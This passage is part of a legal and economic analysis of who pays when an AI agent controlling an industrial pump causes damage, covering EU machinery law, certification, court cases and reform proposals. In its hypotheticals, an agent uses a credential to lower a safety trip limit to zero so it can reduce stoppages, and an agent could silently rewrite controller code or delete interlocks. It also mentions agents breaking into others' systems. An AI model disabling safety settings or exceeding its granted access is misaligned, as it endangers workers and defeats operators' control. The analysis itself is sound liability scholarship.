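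The records in the table would be of limited use to the plant operator. The five-year log and the one-year record of safety decisions are kept "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity when an authority asks, and the Regulation gives the owner of a broken machine no right to see them. Both records also concern safety software, so neither would have to include the agent's command to run at 90 percent, which was an ordinary operating command.

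### What the 2026 amendment changed

Before July 2026, an AI safety system in a machine could fall under both the Machinery Regulation, which governed the machine, and the AI Act, which added requirements for high-risk AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) ended most of this overlap when it took effect on 27 July.

Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. For products under Section A, the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply alongside the product law. For products under Section B, only a few articles of the AI Act apply, and any other AI requirements have to come from the product law. The amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

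The Commission must now add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules it makes under powers given by the European Parliament and the Council. They must apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the amended text, which requires the new rules to reflect these parts of the AI Act:

- the technical requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight and accuracy
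- quality management
- keeping automatic logs
- monitoring after sale
- reporting serious incidents

The deployer's duties aren't on the list, so plant operators won't acquire them through these delegated acts.

The meaning of "self-evolving" will also affect which AI the delegated acts cover. They apply to AI that is high-risk because it is a safety component of a machine or is itself a machine. Under the AI Act, such AI is generally high-risk only if the product also needs third-party assessment. If a frozen model falls outside the two AI categories and no other rule calls for a notified body, the new AI requirements will probably not apply to it either.

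Until standards on AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act and receive the same presumption of conformity. This may not help much at first, because the AI Act's standards are late, which the European Union gives as one reason for the amendment.

The argument for the change is that it simplifies compliance, and a small machine builder will find one law easier to follow than two. According to EUROGIP, a manufacturer should no longer need separate assessments of an AI component under the AI Act and of the machine under the Machinery Regulation. The change probably removes less duplication than this suggests, because the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery had advised in 2025 that a machinery notified body could check the AI Act's requirements without becoming a full notified body under that Act. The amendment's recitals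 also describe the AI Act as complementing product laws "without duplicating them".

In November 2025, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed industry's request to delay the AI provisions. It argued that machines with AI safety functions are rightly classed as high-risk, that assessment by a notified body is crucial to using them safely, and that postponing this assessment would lead to more uncertainty and more non-compliant machines.

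The ETUC's statement came before the amendment, which kept the independent assessment the unions were defending. Their concern about uncertainty is harder to dismiss, because the amendment also postponed the AI Act's requirements for AI in products by a year, to August 2028. For about 18 months after January 2027, notified bodies will have to judge AI safety systems by the general wording of Annex III. After that, whether workers have the same protection will depend on delegated acts that the Commission has not yet adopted.

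### Does an agent added later need independent assessment?

A supervisory agent connected to an existing machine will usually fall outside both AI categories, even if it learns continuously, because it controls production rather than performing a safety function. The agent may not even be a product under the Machinery Regulation, which covers separately sold software only if it is a safety component.

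| The agent's job | Notified body needed for the agent? |
|---|---|
| Gives advice | No, unless the advice is part of a protective measure |
| Changes setpoints | No, if it has no safety function |
| Rewrites controller logic | No for ordinary production logic; possibly if it generates or changes safety logic |
| Performs a safety function that protects people | Yes if it is self-evolving; otherwise it depends on Part B and the available standards |

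The law is therefore strictest about AI meant to prevent accidents, and requires no outside check of production AI that could cause them. This odd result has some logic, because people who rely on a safety function may take fewer precautions of their own. The EU also expects the rest of the control system to keep people safe whatever the production software does. If it does this with a conventional trip, which uses no machine learning, the trip also falls outside the AI categories.

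An integrator that sold an agent to perform a safety function would find it harder to get the system certified than to find a notified body to assess it. The notified body may issue a certificate only if the system meets the requirements, one of which is that errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations. There is no accepted method of showing that a large language model meets this requirement.

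### When connecting an agent makes someone the manufacturer

Even if the agent needs no assessment, connecting it to the pump can be a substantial modification. A company that carries out a substantial modification becomes the manufacturer under the Regulation, and must assess the risks, document the machine and declare on its sole responsibility that the machine complies. The product liability directive uses product safety law's definition of a substantial modification where there is one, so whether the connection counts as one also affects who can be sued if somebody is injured.

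A change is substantial only if it meets all of these conditions:

- Somebody makes it, by physical or digital means, after the machine is on the market or in service.
- The manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve modifying the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

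A single command to run at 90 percent isn't a modification if the pump maker designed the pump to run at that speed. Connecting the agent may be one, because it can raise the risk even if every setpoint stays within range. In the earlier low-flow example, an agent that causes the trip to be needed more often shortens the expected time between failures of protection. If such a failure could injure someone, the third condition is met.

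Many projects will not meet the last condition. If the pump's existing trip is good enough for the agent's extra demands, the plant needs no new protection, so connecting the agent isn't a substantial modification. If workers' safety requires a new trip and engineers have to modify the existing safety control system to add it, the change probably is substantial. A plant can't avoid this by leaving the trip out, because the test is what the change requires, not what the plant installs.

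Because the hypothetical pump had no low-flow trip, its owner could argue that there was no safety control system to modify. The argument is weaker if the pump has an emergency stop circuit that a new trip would have to use. If nobody could be near the pump, connecting the agent would probably not be a substantial modification, because a danger only to the pump isn't a hazard under Annex III.

The outcome also depends on the pump maker's risk assessment and instructions. If they allow for control by outside software within stated limits, an integrator that stays within those limits is making a change the manufacturer foresaw. If the instructions don't cover outside software, the integrator itself has to work out the effect on safety. Official advice on these questions isn't ready either. *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)*, a report by the construction equipment makers' association CECE, listed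 substantial modification among the guide's unfinished topics in April, and that topic wasn't among the four chapters endorsed in November.

The new manufacturer is whoever "carries out" the modification. That is normally the integrator if it designs and installs the connection, and the plant operator if its own staff do the work. These duties cover only the machine or part that the change affects, so connecting an agent to one pump doesn't require reassessing the whole plant. Because an ordinary pump isn't listed in Annex I, the new manufacturer could do the assessment without a notified body. It would still have to consider foreseeable abnormal situations, including the obvious case of a shut valve.

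### An agent that rewrites controller logic

New controller code is more likely than a new setpoint to count as a substantial modification, but the same conditions apply. The agent might change how gradually the pump speeds up, which may not affect anyone's safety. But if it deletes an interlock that protects workers, it creates a danger that the plant can remove only by restoring the interlock or adding equivalent protection, which will usually mean modifying the safety control system.

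The Regulation is written for modifications that a person or company decides to make. An agent with access to the PLC's program could make one without anyone knowing. The new manufacturer would then most plausibly be the company that controlled the agent at the time. That would usually be the plant operator, or the integrator if it still ran the agent under a service contract.

That company would have to complete its assessment before putting the modified pump back into service. A plant could hardly use an agent lawfully if it rewrote safety-related code and ran it immediately, because there would be no time for the assessment. Complying is much easier if the agent only drafts the code, since engineers can then review the draft, decide whether the change is substantial and, if it is, reassess the pump before the code runs.

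## Does a certificate limit or shift liability?

A certificate rarely settles who pays for a broken machine. It can help a manufacturer show that it designed a controller carefully, and the certificate's conditions can show that another company misused the controller. But a court will still ask what each company did about the danger that caused the accident. The organisation that issued the certificate occasionally has to pay too.

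### Certification, conformity and fault

Companies can easily confuse a voluntary certificate or a presumption of conformity with a finding that nobody was at fault:

| | Who decides | Question |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 certificate | A private certifier, usually hired by the manufacturer | Does this item, as documented, meet the standard? |
| Presumption of conformity | EU law, unless somebody proves otherwise | Does the product meet the legal requirements that a harmonised standard covers? |
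| Finding on fault | A court, after the accident | Did this company take reasonable care against this danger? |

A certifier can correctly find that the pump's controller runs its program reliably, even though the program has no low-flow trip. The presumption of conformity is also narrow. Under the old Machinery Directive, the EU listed EN IEC 62061, a related standard for machine controls, but not IEC 61508. EUROGIP points out that the legal requirements still apply in full where no harmonised standard exists, as with AI in machinery in August 2026.

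A certificate also allows for some failures. Suppose a certified low-flow trip fails once in 150 demands, and integrators configure 1 trip in 100 so badly that it never works. If a trip fails to act, the probability that bad configuration was the reason is:

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 1/150) ≈ 60%

With these invented figures, a configuration error is the more likely explanation, even though the trip is certified and 99 percent of installations are correct. A court would still want evidence about the particular trip.

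### Compliance under EU law

Breaking a safety rule weakens a manufacturer's legal position more than following one strengthens it. Under the European Union's product liability directive, courts presume that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules. IEC 61508 is voluntary, so failing to meet it doesn't trigger the presumption by itself, but a claimant can still use the standard as evidence of the safety that people were entitled to expect.

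Following the rules is a complete defence only if the law itself caused the defect (Article 11). Suppose a regulation banned automatic trips on fire pumps, and a pump without one burst and burned a worker. The manufacturer could use the defence because it couldn't lawfully have fitted a trip. The Machinery Regulation will rarely force a defect in this way, since most of its requirements set a goal and leave the design to the manufacturer. Harmonised standards are optional, so following one doesn't establish the defence.

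Only individuals can claim under the directive, but French strict liability law also protects business property. Under Article 1245-9 of the French Civil Code, a producer may be liable even if it followed existing standards or had official authorisation.

### Compliance in American and English courts

American courts generally treat compliance with safety rules as evidence of whether a design is defective. Under section 4 of the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement, a design that breaks an applicable safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risk the rule was meant to reduce. A design that complies can still be defective, though the court should consider its compliance.

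Geistfeld (2023) distinguishes rules that set a minimum standard of safety from rules that fully resolve the safety question. A manufacturer has a much stronger argument if it followed a rule of the second kind. IEC 61508 leaves the people who analyse the plant's hazards to decide whether the pump needed a low-flow trip, so the standard couldn't have settled that question.

Texas gives more weight to compliance than most states do. It presumes that a manufacturer isn't liable if its product met a mandatory federal safety standard for the risk in question, although the claimant can rebut this. Meeting a voluntary international standard doesn't create the presumption.

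The Pennsylvania Supreme Court took the opposite approach in *Sullivan v. Werner Co* (2023), a case about a worker who fell through a scaffold. It upheld a ruling that barred the manufacturer from telling the jury that the scaffold met government and industry standards. The lower courts had reasoned that such evidence shows care, which is relevant to negligence but not to strict liability.

Faegre Drinker's *Pennsylvania Stays in a Minority of Two States* explains that nearly every other state admits evidence of compliance with industry and government standards. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court's ruling against such evidence may be open to challenge because the lead opinion reflects the views of only three of six justices, according to Bowman and Brooke's *PA Supreme Court Rejects Industry and Government Standards as Viable Defense*.

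In negligence cases, following industry practice isn't a complete defence. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugs without working radios, the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that courts must ultimately decide what care requires. A published standard is better evidence of reasonable care than common practice, because a committee has at least considered the danger. This argument is weak if the committee never considered the particular danger, such as an AI agent changing pump speeds.

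English courts take a similar approach. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), a case about an artificial hip that broke, the High Court said that compliance with appropriate standards can carry considerable weight but isn't a complete defence. Failing to meet a voluntary standard doesn't prove a defect either. In *Pollard v Tesco* (2006), a toddler swallowed dishwasher powder from a bottle whose child-resistant cap was easier to open than a British Standard allowed. The Court of Appeal held that the bottle wasn't defective, because the public was entitled to expect only that the cap would be harder to open than an ordinary screw-top.

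Standards can matter more in negligence. In *Ward v The Ritz Hotel* (1992), a guest fell over a balcony balustrade lower than a British Standard recommended, and the Court of Appeal treated the standard as strong evidence of what precautions were sensible. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), the Supreme Court decided that ordinary employers could rely for years on an official code about factory noise, but that two larger companies had to act earlier because they knew more about the risk. Like those two companies, an integrator that has seen its agent reverse the sign of a command can't rely on a general standard to excuse it from dealing with that danger.

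### How a certificate's scope moves blame

A component certified under IEC 61508 should come with a safety manual that identifies the hardware and software version, describes what the component does and sets limits on its use. If somebody goes beyond those limits, the manual becomes evidence against them. Suppose a certified controller includes a low-flow trip:

| Condition in the certificate or manual | What falls outside it | Who would have to explain |
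|---|---|---|
| The plant needs the trip no more than once a year | An agent sends a dangerous speed every month | The integrator, if it didn't recalculate the demand |
| Only authorised engineers change the trip's settings | The agent's credential can change them | The integrator that set up the credential and the operator that approved it |
| The controller runs software version 4.1 | Version 4.2 goes live before anyone assesses it | The company that released or installed the update |

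Even if a change takes the system outside the certificate's scope, the claimant still has to show that the change caused the damage. If version 4.2 only changed the colour of a warning light, for example, the pump would have failed anyway.

If a controller is connected to an agent that the certifier never considered, the certificate may still describe the controller accurately, but the operator can no longer infer much from it about the whole installation. The operator should ask the integrator which of the certificate's assumptions still hold, and get a new assessment of those that don't.

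The manufacturer can't always blame the company that connected the agent, because connections to other products can be foreseeable. If a controller accepts outside commands but its manual doesn't mention them, the certificate's narrow scope could count against the manufacturer.

### The breast implant cases

The best-known European cases on a certifier's liability concern breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). PIP secretly filled many of them with industrial silicone instead of the approved gel, and went into liquidation in 2010. Patients and distributors sued TÜV Rheinland because it had assessed PIP's quality system as a notified body.

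In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, a German patient claimed 40,000 euros from TÜV. TÜV had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and had never inspected its business records or had the implants inspected. The court held that the medical device rules imposed no general duty to make surprise visits, inspect devices or examine business records. However, a notified body must be alert and take all necessary steps if evidence suggests that a device may break the rules.

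The court also held that a notified body's role is to protect the devices' end users, but that national law determines whether those users can claim compensation from the body. The EU rules required notified bodies to carry liability insurance, but that didn't give patients a right to sue. *Defective medical devices* (Palmer and Campbell, 2017) also stresses that the ruling leaves direct liability to national courts.

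French courts then had to decide whether TÜV should have noticed the fraud. In 2018 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, overturned a judgment that had favoured TÜV. Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) explains that TÜV said it had checked PIP's raw material records, which could have revealed that the gel purchased did not match the implants sold. In February 2021 an appeal court upheld TÜV's liability and admitted claims from 13,456 women, according to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021).

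The evidence against TÜV was unusually clear. The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023) records that PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004 but made about 20,000 implants that year. PIP hid the industrial gel when it knew auditors were coming, but it didn't falsify its records of approved gel purchases. The court upheld the finding that TÜV had been careless but overturned the award of damages because the lower court had held TÜV responsible from April 2001, before the fraud began.

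A second ruling that day, the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), matters more to businesses because it confirmed that distributors as well as patients could recover losses caused by TÜV's failings. One distributor received a provisional 3,000 euros for damage to its reputation. TÜV's French sister company was also liable because its auditors had played down the problems they found and recommended keeping the certification.

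TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) emphasises that criminal courts had found TÜV to be a victim of PIP's fraud, and that the Cour de cassation had sent the cases to the Court of Appeal in Lyon. But a certifier that was deceived may also have been careless. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, report that the Cour de cassation accepted twice more in 2024 that the certifier could be liable.

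### Could a machinery certifier be liable?

The duty to be alert should carry over fairly well to notified bodies under the Machinery Regulation, which can also suspend or withdraw certificates. It fits best where the notified body keeps auditing a manufacturer's quality system, as TÜV did. A notified body that only examines one sample of a design has fewer chances to notice changes. Ordinary pumps don't involve a notified body, so there is none to sue.

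An IEC 61508 certifier usually works under a private contract, so the duties in *Schmitt* don't apply to it directly. Certifiers also aren't among the companies the EU's product liability directive makes liable, and a certification mark on a controller wouldn't normally present the certifier as the controller's manufacturer.

National law therefore decides whether the owner of a broken machine can sue the certifier:

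- France is the most promising country for such a claim. In the distributors' case, the Cour de cassation restated the rule that an outsider can sue in tort over a breach of contract that caused it loss. But under a 2024 French ruling, the defendant can rely on the contract's liability limits against that outsider.
- In Germany, the Federal Court of Justice accepted in 2020 that patients could sue a notified body for breaking the medical device rules. A plant operator would find it harder to show that machinery rules aimed at preventing injuries also protect its equipment and profits.
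- England is difficult for equipment owners. In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), a surveyor let a damaged ship sail after temporary repairs, and it sank with its cargo. The House of Lords held that the surveyor's organisation owed the cargo's owners no duty of care, although their loss was physical. By contrast, in *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who certified a light aircraft owed a duty to an injured passenger.
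- In the US, a company that carelessly performs a safety service for somebody else can be liable for physical harm to other people or their property. In *Hempstead v General Fire Extinguisher* (1967), a federal court allowed a claim against Underwriters Laboratories, which had approved the design of an extinguisher that exploded. A plant operator's claim would be stronger if it had relied on the certificate when it bought the controller.

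Even in France, the plant operator would need evidence that the certifier missed a warning sign. Reports of failed trips from other plants might be enough. But an agent connected after the certifier finished its work would not count, unless the certifier later learned about it.

### A certified controller and an uncertified agent

If the controller in the pump case had an IEC 61508 certificate but no low-flow trip, the certificate would make little difference to liability, because the controller didn't fail.

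The certificate matters more if the controller did have a trip, set to stop the motor when the flow fell below 20 cubic metres an hour. The safety manual forbids outside software from changing that limit, but the integrator gives the agent a credential that lets it do so. The agent's instructions are to reduce stoppages, so it lowers the limit to zero. A week later a worker shuts the valve, the agent requests 90 percent, and the pump overheats.

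The controller's manufacturer has a strong defence if its manual explained how to lock the setting and the lock would have worked. The integrator has a weak defence because it ignored a written warning about this danger. A court could reduce the plant operator's damages if its staff approved the credential or saw the new limit and did nothing. There is little reason to blame the certifier, because the controller it assessed tripped at the specified limit.

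The result changes if the manual never mentioned outside software and the controller let any device on the network change the limit, because the manufacturer then sold a safety controller that any connected program could disable. If the plant bought the controller separately, the pump, motor and pipework are other property under English law, so the operator could claim up to the full 1.15 million euros from a careless manufacturer, subject to any contract between them and any reduction for the operator's own carelessness. If the certifier saw the open interface in the design documents and ignored it, a French court might hold the certifier liable as well, but an English court probably wouldn't.

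The plant operator can also use the certificate when negotiating contracts. It could require the integrator to keep the agent within the safety manual's conditions and to get a new assessment before exceeding them. If the integrator then gave the agent access to the trip's settings, it would clearly breach the contract.

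## Which reforms would change who pays?

Most proposed reforms would not help the pump's owner, because they protect consumers, injured people or outsiders, not a company whose own agent destroyed its own equipment. The owner would gain most from a reform that made it easier to sue the model developer, since the two have no contract, and so no liability cap limits what the owner could recover.

### The EU's abandoned proposals

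In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove. The Commission intended it to cover any kind of victim and any damage that national law already compensates, so companies could have used it in claims over damage to their property.

The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. Courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault caused the AI's output if the claimant proved three things:

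- the defendant broke a duty of care meant to prevent this kind of damage
- the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output
- the output caused the damage

For AI that isn't high-risk, the presumption applied only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove.

The directive would have done little for the pump's owner. The agent is probably not high-risk, so the disclosure rule wouldn't have applied. The presumption of a causal link wouldn't have added anything on the missing valve data, because the expert's experiment in the first set of logs already proves that the missing data influenced the agent's output. Nor would it have helped with the missing interlock, which didn't influence the output because an interlock acts after the model has chosen a speed. The presumption might have helped if the developer had retired the model before anyone could test it, but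 the owner would still have had to prove carelessness first. The directive also contained nothing on liability caps.

In October 2020 the European Parliament had gone further, asking the Commission for a law making operators of high-risk AI strictly liable. Its draft covered damage to the property of a "natural or legal person", which includes companies. But operators of the AI system could not claim under the draft, which defined them as those who control the system's risks and benefit from its use, along with those who provide continuing technical support. The plant operator fits the first description, so it couldn't have claimed for damage to its own pump.

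The 2020 draft would have changed who pays, but to the plant operator's disadvantage. If the pump's casing had burst and wrecked a compressor at the factory next door, the plant operator would have owed that factory up to 1 million euros for the property damage, however careful the operator had been, provided the agent was on the high-risk list.

The Commission withdrew the 2022 proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 22 October 2026 the European Parliament debated whether to revive it. Socialist and Green members called the withdrawal a mistake and said AI companies should answer for harm as other manufacturers do. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook and that Europe doesn't need more regulation.

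Kokalari's argument is reasonable about safety rules, but it doesn't address compensation. The division isn't strictly along party lines. In an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, named Axel Voss, a centre-right member who led the work on the 2020 draft, among those who see gaps in the law that leave European businesses as well as individuals exposed. But the debate stems from incidents in which AI companies' agents broke into other organisations' systems. A law written for those cases might not help a company harmed by an agent it chose to use.

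### The British review

The Law Commission, which recommends law reforms in England and Wales, is reviewing the Consumer Protection Act 1987. Its *Product Liability* (2025), which sets out the review's terms of reference, describes the Act as "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. Consultation on the provisional proposals opened on 8 October 2026 and closes on 14 January 2027. The final report is due in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to act on it.

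The Law Commission's *Product liability* web page describes proposals that would treat software and AI systems as products however a company supplies them. The injured worker in Birmingham could then sue over a cloud agent. The proposals would also cover property used for both private and professional purposes, which would help the farmer whose pump serves the dairy and the kitchen. A pump in a factory has no private use, so its owner would apparently still have no strict liability claim.

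### Is a customer a third party?

Several American bills would make AI developers pay for harm. The broadest is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, though most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. An earlier outline (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) also provides for civil penalties and lets states adopt stronger protections, so laws such as California's AB 316 should survive.

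Whether the pump's owner counts as a "third party" depends on how the term is defined. It could mean anyone without a contract with the developer, which would include the owner because it bought the agent from the integrator. If it instead means only those uninvolved in the agent's use, such as the factory next door, the owner wouldn't qualify because the agent was working for it.

The second reading seems more natural, since an action "against" a third party suggests harm to an outsider. The first would also, oddly, let a plant sue the developer if it bought the agent through an integrator but not if it connected the same model itself. Even on the first reading, the owner would have to show that the action was unintended, which would be hard because the integrator built the agent to change pump speeds. The owner would have a much better case if the agent had ignored an instruction to stay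 below 80 percent.

Other bills raise similar difficulties. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make developers liable even if they took reasonable care (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). But *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes it as a bill to help third parties sue, so the owner would face the same argument about whether it counts as one. A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy covers developers and operators of agents involved in hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*), but the pump's agent used the credential it had and didn't hack anything.

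The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill, looks more useful. It would apply product liability law to AI systems, and the text published by the Senate Judiciary Committee defines a claimant as "any person", which in American statutes normally includes companies. The owner would no longer have to argue that an agent is a product, but would still have to show that the developer's model was defective, which is difficult.

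The Future of Life Institute (2026) has written two model bills for American states. One treats the developer of a frontier model (one of the most advanced AI models) as its manufacturer, and voids business contracts that shift the developer's liability onto others. If the owner won a claim against the developer, the developer couldn't use an indemnity to recover the money from the integrator. The integrator's own cap of 60,000 euros would apparently stand, since it doesn't protect the developer. The second bill, as the institute summarises it, imposes strict liability only for catastrophic harm, so it probably wouldn't cover one broken pump.

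### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply?

The usual reason for making AI developers liable, according to an article in Lawfare, is that the threat of damages encourages them to work more safely. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made a more general version of this argument in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Society pays both for accidents and for preventing them, so the law should put the loss on whoever can reduce the total cost the most. This is the party whose precaution has the largest b − c, where c is the precaution's cost and b is the reduction in expected loss.

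Suppose the pump accident has a 1 in 50 chance of happening each year without precautions. The expected loss is then 23,000 euros a year (1,150,000 ÷ 50). The other figures below are also invented, except the integrator's cost, which is the 4,000-euro price of the sensor and interlock from the earlier example, spread over five years.

| Party | Precaution | Cost a year | Accidents prevented | Net saving a year |
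|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to ask for missing readings | €500 per plant | 30% | €6,400 |
| Integrator | Fit a valve sensor and an interlock | €800 | 95% | €21,050 |
| Plant operator | Cut the pump's power during maintenance | €500 | 90% | €20,200 |

The integrator ranks slightly ahead of the plant operator, but the order would reverse if the interlock cost more than 1,650 euros a year. A court or legislature will rarely know such numbers well enough to choose between the two.

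Choosing only one of them would also be a mistake. With the interlock in place, the remaining expected loss is 1,150 euros a year. Cutting the power costs 500 euros a year and would prevent 90 percent of that loss, or 1,035 euros, so it is still worth doing. But if the integrator had to pay for every accident, the operator would be spending the 500 euros to save the integrator money. The existing rules on a claimant's own carelessness deal with this problem.

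The developer's precaution isn't worth its cost at this plant once the other two are in place, because it would save only about 35 euros a year. It can still make sense for a developer to pay when many plants use the same model. For example, if a model sometimes reverses the sign of a command, the developer might be able to fix it once for 1 million euros, while a separate check would cost 3,000 euros at each plant. The developer's fix would then be cheaper if more than 333 plants used the model.

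Under this argument, different companies are responsible for different failures. Stanciuc reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators liable for what they build. That works well for faults in the model but badly for a missing valve reading. Eastland (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the developer and the user both shape how a model behaves.

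### Can businesses settle this themselves?

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach an efficient arrangement wherever the law first puts the loss. If the law leaves the loss with the plant, the plant would still be willing to pay the integrator 2,000 euros a year for an interlock that costs 800 and saves nearly 22,000. A new liability rule would therefore change the contract price without making the pump safer.

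A comment on the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional similarly argues that contracts can help even with some harms to outsiders and that tort law should have a narrow role. The argument is stronger for the pump, because its owner isn't an outsider. The owner negotiated with the integrator and can buy machinery insurance.

Unequal bargaining power affects the price of a contract more reliably than its terms, because a powerful supplier can usually earn more by selling protection that customers value than by refusing to sell it. This weakens the critics' objection that many customers can't negotiate, although a small plant still won't persuade a large model developer to rewrite its standard terms.

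Missing information is the more serious problem. If the plant operator thinks the accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, it expects to lose 1,150 euros a year and will refuse to pay 5,000 for better cover. If the true chance is 1 in 50, the expected loss is 23,000 euros a year and refusing is a mistake. The integrator and the developer may have test results that would correct the estimate, but they have little reason to volunteer them during a sale.

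For losses between businesses, disclosure seems a better first step than voiding liability caps. If suppliers had to share error rates, known faults and planned model changes, plant operators could decide for themselves whether to pay for a higher cap. Voiding caps would protect operators who don't read test results, but it would also raise the price for those who already have good safety trips and cheap insurance.

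### Compulsory insurance

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes three policies for harm by AI agents: ordinary tort liability, immunity for developers that accept measures such as outside audits, and no-fault compensation. Immunity would hurt the pump's owner, because it could remove the only defendant whose liability isn't capped by contract. No-fault compensation would help, but the owner can already get something close to it by buying machinery breakdown insurance.

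Compulsory insurance could support any liability rule. The European Parliament's 2020 draft required operators of high-risk AI to insure their liability, and the Commission's 2022 proposal would have required a later review of whether insurance was needed. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 already makes the insurer of a self-driving vehicle pay the victim first, and the insurer can then pursue whoever was responsible. But the Act excludes damage to the vehicle itself, which corresponds to the owner's pump in an industrial case.

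If the law made integrators insure their liability, the pump's owner would benefit only when the integrator owed more than it could pay. The liability cap would still apply. Insurers also have few past losses to base prices on, so they might charge too much or insist on exclusions like those some already use. A compulsory scheme would then keep small integrators out of the market and do little to protect their customers.

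### Shaik's scheme for industrial systems

Shaik proposes a "Risk-Proportional Liability Framework" that divides a loss according to who could have prevented the harm, who could have foreseen the failure, and who knew about limitations that others didn't. Companies could adopt it in their contracts, and Shaik intends it to work with existing insurance. Unlike most of the bills, it is designed for disputes between industrial companies, so it could apply directly to a dispute over the pump.

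The difficulty is turning three principles into one bill. Suppose an expert divides responsibility under each principle like this:

| | Model developer | Integrator | Plant operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| Foreseeability | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Information | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Share if all three count equally | 17% | 43% | 40% |
| Share if control counts for half | 12.5% | 42.5% | 45% |

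The plant operator would bear 460,000 euros under the first weighting and 517,500 under the second. Another expert could reasonably choose different percentages for every cell. The parties could fix the weights in the contract, but they would still argue about the percentages after an accident. An insurer would also find it hard to price a share that nobody knows in advance.

The integrator would also have to agree to a share of almost 500,000 euros under either weighting, and it would probably charge much more for the agent in return.
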